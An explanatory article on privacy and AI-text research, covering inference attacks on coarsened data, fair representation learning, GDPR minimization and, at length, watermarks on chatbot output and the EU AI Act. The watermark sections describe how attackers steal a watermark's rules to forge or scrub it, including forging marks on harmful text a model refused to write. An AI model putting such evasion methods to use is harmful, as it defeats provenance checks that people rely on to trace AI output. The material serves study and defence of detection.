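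The researchers defined eight kinds of attack, including average reconstruction. Some attackers report only their most confident guesses, or already know part of a person's record. Others combine two breaches, link records from different sources or try to single out one individual. Several of these attacks did better than the average suggests. Attackers made fewer errors with two breaches that used different ranges than with either one alone, so an organization that keeps changing its ranges can weaken its own protection. In one coarsened version of 223,531 census records, 44 combinations of answers each matched exactly one person.

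### Data altered to hide an attribute

Fair representation learning also alters data before anyone uses it. A company converts its records into a new form that hides an attribute such as sex, then gives them to several teams, who can build whatever models they need without discriminating. In *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning*, Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers had been testing these methods badly. Staab was the fourth of the five authors.

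Most earlier papers judged a method mainly on one prediction task, often the same task they had used to train it. A method could then do well by discarding everything except its answer to that task. If the task is to predict whether someone earns over $50,000, a record containing only "yes" or "no" can score as well as a detailed one, but it is useless to a team that wants to predict commuting times.

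Pouget and colleagues built a benchmark, TransFair, from census and hospital data, with four additional tasks for each dataset. They measured unfairness as the largest difference between groups in how often a model predicts a given outcome. All five methods they tested did reasonably well on tasks similar to the training task and worse on unrelated ones. On some hospital tasks, the data meant to be fair produced larger gaps between groups than the untreated data. The study covers only two datasets and one definition of fairness, but it shows that a good result on the training task doesn't always carry over to other tasks.

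Vertical data minimization avoids part of this problem because it has a narrower goal. It keeps only the detail needed for one stated task, which is also close to what is legally required.

### What the law says about inferred facts

Under Article 4 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data is any information about a living person who is identified or could be. This definition applies however the information was obtained, so it can cover a location that a model inferred as well as one that the person typed. In "Beyond Memorization", Staab and colleagues argue that all eight attributes they tested qualify, because each could help identify someone when combined with other facts. Article 9 adds stricter protection for especially sensitive data, such as religion and sexual orientation.

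The minimization principle in Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. Regulators had issued at least 166 fines for violations by 2023, according to *From Principle to Practice*. One tax agency was fined €2.75 million after it used applicants' citizenship to detect childcare benefit fraud, when knowing whether they were residents would have been enough.

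The law does not specify how to measure necessity, so if exact ages make a model one percentage point more accurate, Article 5 doesn't settle whether they are necessary. In *SoK*, a review of minimization techniques, Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) define minimization as any change that reduces the information available to an attacker. A company could meet this technical definition while still collecting more than its purpose requires. They also note that engineers are often unsure whether established privacy techniques satisfy their legal duties.

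In the anonymization paper, Staab and colleagues also argue that testing whether a model can still infer an attribute fits the law better than counting deleted names. This goes further than the GDPR's text, since the phrase they rely on, "reasonably inferred", comes from a US Department of Labor definition. Their test is a sensible way to find leaks, but passing it doesn't make a text legally anonymous. A comment that GPT-4 can no longer trace to a city may still be personal data if someone else can connect it to its writer.

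## Can watermarks on AI-generated text be trusted?

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider places in a model's word choices. Readers can't see it, but anyone with the secret key can test for it. The models that COMPL-AI tested in 2024 had no watermarks. By late 2026, Google was marking text from its Gemini app, Anthropic was marking text from its Claude models, and EU law required providers to make AI output detectable. How much people can trust a watermark depends on whether someone without the key can forge it (spoofing) or remove it (scrubbing).

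### Counting green tokens

Researchers at the University of Maryland published the most widely studied design in 2023. Before each new token, software uses the secret key and the last few tokens to divide the model's vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. It slightly raises the probability of every green token, then draws the next token as usual. The lists change with the preceding tokens, so "river" might be green after "the wide" and red after "a cold". The finished text contains more green tokens than chance would produce, though no single word reveals the watermark.

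To test a text, the key holder recreates the lists and counts. If the text has L tokens, g of them are green, and γ is the share of green tokens expected by chance, the score is

z = (g − γL) / √(Lγ(1 − γ))

The top line is the surplus of green tokens, and the bottom line is the standard deviation, the usual size of chance variation. Suppose γ is 0.25 and 80 of 200 tokens are green. Chance would give about 50, with a standard deviation of about 6.1, so z is 30 / 6.1, or about 4.9. About one in two million unmarked texts would score that high. Shorter texts give much weaker evidence. If the same 40 percent of tokens are green in a 50-token comment, z is only about 2.4, which about one in 140 unmarked comments would reach.

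The provider chooses the score at which the detector reports a watermark, which sets the false positive rate. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a university that checks 20,000 honestly written essays should expect about 20 false alarms, assuming nobody is trying to fool the detector.

### Stealing the rules

Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, dropped that assumption. Every marked answer reveals a little about the secret rules, because green tokens appear more often than in ordinary text. An attacker who collects enough answers can work out roughly which tokens the key favors without seeing the key. The attacker can then forge the watermark by writing with those tokens, or remove it by paraphrasing a marked text while avoiding them.

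The researchers tested forgery and removal attacks on several research watermarks, using two Llama 2 models. The attacker could query the watermarked model but had no access to the detector. The researchers set the detector's false positive rate to 1 in 1,000. A forgery counted as a success only if GPT-4 also rated the writing highly, and a removal only if the paraphrase kept the original meaning. Both attacks succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on average against the design that earlier work had recommended as the most promising. After a one-time cost of less than $50, the attacker could forge any number of texts.

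The scrubbing result overturned an earlier finding that long texts keep their watermark when someone paraphrases them. On texts of about 1,000 tokens, a standard paraphrasing program almost never removed the mark by itself, but it usually did with the help of the stolen rules. Researchers had also believed that making a watermark harder to forge would make it easier to remove. If the lists depend on more of the preceding tokens, an attacker has more rules to learn, but each changed word also disturbs the lists for more of the words after it. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev showed that designs thought to resist removal were vulnerable to both forgery and removal.

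An attacker could also forge the watermark on text that the watermarked model would refuse to write. One of the Llama 2 models refused every request in a harmful set. The attacker used a less cautious model to answer those requests and added the forged watermark, about as successfully as with harmless requests. Forged text could therefore appear to prove that a company's chatbot wrote something it would have refused to write.

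The researchers attacked no real product and knew of no company that had deployed a text watermark at the time. They remained optimistic about the technology, provided that developers test it against attackers first. MIT Technology Review's *It's easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text*, however, reported that such attacks make watermarks "useless". Staab told the magazine that the best watermarks did not meet regulators' requirements. Jovanović still called them the most promising way to detect AI text and said, "If it's better than nothing, it is still useful." Soheil Feizi, a University of Maryland researcher outside the team, said the findings extended to the most advanced chatbots in use, although the experiments covered only Llama 2.

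### Recognizing a forgery

A forger who learns a watermark's rules from examples learns some better than others. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2025), by Gloaguen, Jovanović, Staab and one other author, uses this to tell forgeries from genuine watermarked text. The forger has seen common word sequences many times and reliably picks green tokens after them, but has to guess after rare ones. The provider's software has the key, so it does equally well after both. If green tokens cluster after common sequences, the text is probably a forgery.

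Genuine text can show a weaker version of the same pattern, because the watermark has little influence when only one next word makes sense, and such words tend to come in common phrases. To correct for this, the provider has its own model write a new continuation from the opening of the suspicious text, then compares it with the original.

The researchers set the test to call genuine text forged 1 percent of the time. The share of forgeries it caught varied with the attack and the watermark's design, but most of all with length:

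| Length in tokens | Forgeries caught |
|---|---|
| 500 | 16–62% |
| 1,000 | 37–93% |
| 2,000 | 73–100% |
| 3,000 | 91–100% |

Three thousand tokens is over 2,000 words, far longer than a typical fake quotation or abusive post. The researchers reached that length by joining shorter texts from one source. A provider could do the same with dozens of posts from one account, but would often miss a single forged page. Gloaguen and colleagues also offer no mathematical guarantee that the test will catch a forger, and suspect that attackers who learn the rules more adaptively could avoid leaving these traces. A forger can also avoid learning the rules by editing a genuine watermarked answer. Deleting the word "not", for example, reverses the answer's meaning and leaves nearly all of the watermark in place.

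Other researchers are trying to design watermarks that cannot be forged. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, build on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Changing even a comma in a text invalidates an ordinary signature, so they designed one that tolerates small changes. They prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no realistic attacker can make the detector accept a text unless it closely resembles something the model wrote. Their detector can also recover the original passage, which would reveal the deleted "not".

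The proof covers only texts changed by word substitution, so a thorough paraphrase can still remove the mark. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) also say in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* that no cryptographic design is yet robust, fast and open to public checking at once.

### Open-weight models and document collections

All of these watermarks depend on software that runs alongside the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can switch that software off, so developers have to build the watermark into the model's parameters. According to *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026), a 2025 paper by Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues found that no existing method stayed detectable after common modifications such as quantization and fine-tuning.

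OpenStamp changes only the last layer of the model, so that the model itself favors certain tokens. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, it detected at least 99 percent of marked texts, and the mark survived fine-tuning and paraphrasing better than earlier watermarks. But the developer has to keep the unmarked parameters secret, so the method can't be used on models that are already public. A given score also has no fixed false positive rate, because typical scores for unmarked text vary with who or what wrote it. This is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to use a detection as evidence against a person.

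Ward, a method that Jovanović, Staab and colleagues published in 2024, uses a watermark to help publishers gather evidence that a chatbot is using their articles. Many chatbots rely on a retrieval system, which looks up documents before the chatbot answers. The company running the chatbot is unlikely to let a publisher inspect its files. Instead, the publisher has a watermarked model rewrite the articles before releasing them. The publisher later asks the chatbot questions about the articles' subject and tests the answers for the watermark. One answer is too short to prove much, so Ward combines the evidence from many.

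### SynthID-Text in Gemini and Claude

Google DeepMind published its watermark, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* in 2024. Google uses it for text from the Gemini app and website. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic announced in *How Claude’s text watermark works* that new Claude models would carry a version of it.

A green-list watermark raises the probability of some tokens. SynthID-Text keeps the model's probabilities and changes how the software draws tokens from them. In the simplest version, the software draws two candidates for the next token, scores each using the secret key and the preceding tokens, and picks the one with the higher score. The full system runs several rounds of this, like a knockout tournament. A detector with the key checks whether the tokens in a text have unusually high scores.

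In Anthropic's example, a sentence about the weather could continue with "grey" or "overcast". If the model gives these words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, two candidates drawn with these probabilities will both be "overcast" with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and there will be one of each with probability 0.48. "Overcast" is therefore chosen with probability 0.16 + 0.48 = 0.64 if the key favors it at this point, and 0.16 if the key favors "grey". The key favors each word equally often, so the average is 0.40, the same as without a watermark. A green list generally shifts the average. Google also compared users' ratings of marked and unmarked Gemini answers and found no significant difference.

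In December 2024, three members of Vechev's lab ran the stealing attack on SynthID-Text. Staab was not an author of this study, Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024), in *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*. They used a Llama 2 model on their own computers, not Gemini, and kept the false positive rate at 1 in 1,000. The first two rows below are green-list designs from the original stealing paper (success rates in percent):

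| Watermark | Spoofing | Scrubbing, paraphraser alone | Scrubbing with stolen rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended green-list design | 81 | 2 | 90 |
| Original green-list design | 82 | 26 | 85 |
| SynthID-Text | 4 | over 90 | nearly 100 |

SynthID-Text is much harder to forge than green-list watermarks but much easier to remove. One reason is that its scores depend on more of the preceding tokens, which makes the rules harder to learn and the pattern easier to disturb. It also skips the watermark when a sequence of words repeats, which leaves an attacker less to learn from.

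Collecting three times as many answers raised the attack's success from 4 to 15 percent, even though the researchers hadn't adapted it to SynthID-Text. The lab's forgery test could still detect traces in those forgeries. Anthropic has not published the settings of its own version of the watermark, so the figures for Claude could differ. If they are similar, a detection would be fairly good evidence that Claude was involved, but a negative result would be weak evidence that it wasn't, since the writer could have paraphrased the text to remove the watermark.

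The lab also checked whether an outsider can detect a watermark's presence, using a test from "Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks", which Staab co-wrote. The tester sends a model many similar prompts and looks for preferences that stay the same whenever the preceding words do. In the original paper, this worked cheaply on all three of the most popular families of watermark, and Jovanović and colleagues found that it also works on SynthID-Text. Providers therefore can't rely on keeping a watermark's existence secret from attackers.

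### What a detection proves

Anthropic says that detecting its watermark means only that Claude was probably involved at some point. Detection can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A translation by Claude carries the mark even if a person wrote the original. The mark contains no information about the user. It is weaker in code and factual passages, where the model has fewer equally good words to choose from.

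A negative result is even weaker evidence. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists short passages, heavy editing, paraphrasing and translation among the reasons Claude's text may show no mark. The detector also doesn't have other companies' keys, so it can't distinguish another chatbot's text from a person's. Neither of Anthropic's explanations discusses deliberate forgery, which was the main worry in the stealing paper. Someone accused because of a detection should be able to raise the possibility of forgery, particularly if the text is short.

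A tool for removing Claude's mark appeared soon after the announcement, according to CREATe, a copyright research center at the University of Glasgow. Milis and colleagues found that it cleans up unusual characters, then has another language model rephrase the text. The first step doesn't affect this watermark, which has no hidden characters. The second is ordinary paraphrasing, which the lab had already found in 2024 to work.

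### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect. The duty took effect on August 2, 2026, and systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

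The code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance, and about 190 organizations have signed it, including Anthropic and Google. Signatories promise marks that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible". The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) explains that the marks should withstand both routine processing and deliberate removal, and that signing does not guarantee compliance. For most formats, the code requires several layers of marking, such as a watermark plus a signed metadata label stored in the file. Plain text loses any such label when someone copies and pastes it, which leaves only the watermark. If paraphrasing removes Claude's mark as easily as it removed SynthID-Text in the lab, compliance may depend on what regulators consider feasible.

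Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, said that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts and that the threshold was set at 200 tokens, or about 150 words (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

The law also exempts standard editing, such as correcting grammar. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objects that Claude marks such text anyway, since the watermark applies to everything the model outputs. Anthropic, however, expects that a light proofread will often change too few words for the watermark to be detectable.

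When the duty took effect, OpenAI's list of marked content included images and audio but not text, Search Engine Journal reported. Anthropic has since extended its watermark to older models and now lists 19 models, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. On six of the older ones, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how the model chooses tokens.

### Who can run the test

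In August, Anthropic promised a detection service "soon". The service is now in private preview for regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organizations, civil society groups and some business customers. Stellman (2026) reports in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still could not test a text for Claude's mark in late November. A university can apply for access, but a student it accuses may be unable to repeat the test.

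The code allows this. It generally requires free detection tools, but it limits watermark detection in free-form text to specialists because the method is less reliable, according to the law firm PLMJ. Providers also have a security reason to keep detectors private, since an attacker with a detector can keep editing a text until the result changes.

Milis and colleagues, some of whom work at Meta, measured how much a public detector would help such an attacker. For one common watermark design, rephrasing removed the mark from 70.4 percent of texts without a detector, 81.4 percent with one that answers only yes or no, and 99.9 percent with one that shows a score for every token. Forgery by rephrasing almost never worked without a detector or with yes-or-no answers, but it worked on 20.8 percent of texts when the attacker could see the token scores.

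They propose splitting the watermark between two keys and publishing a detector for only one of them. Anyone could then run a basic check. An attacker who used the public detector to forge a mark would strengthen only the public half, and the provider, who holds both keys, could spot the imbalance. In their tests, the strongest forgeries passed the public detector almost every time, but the provider's check caught most of them.
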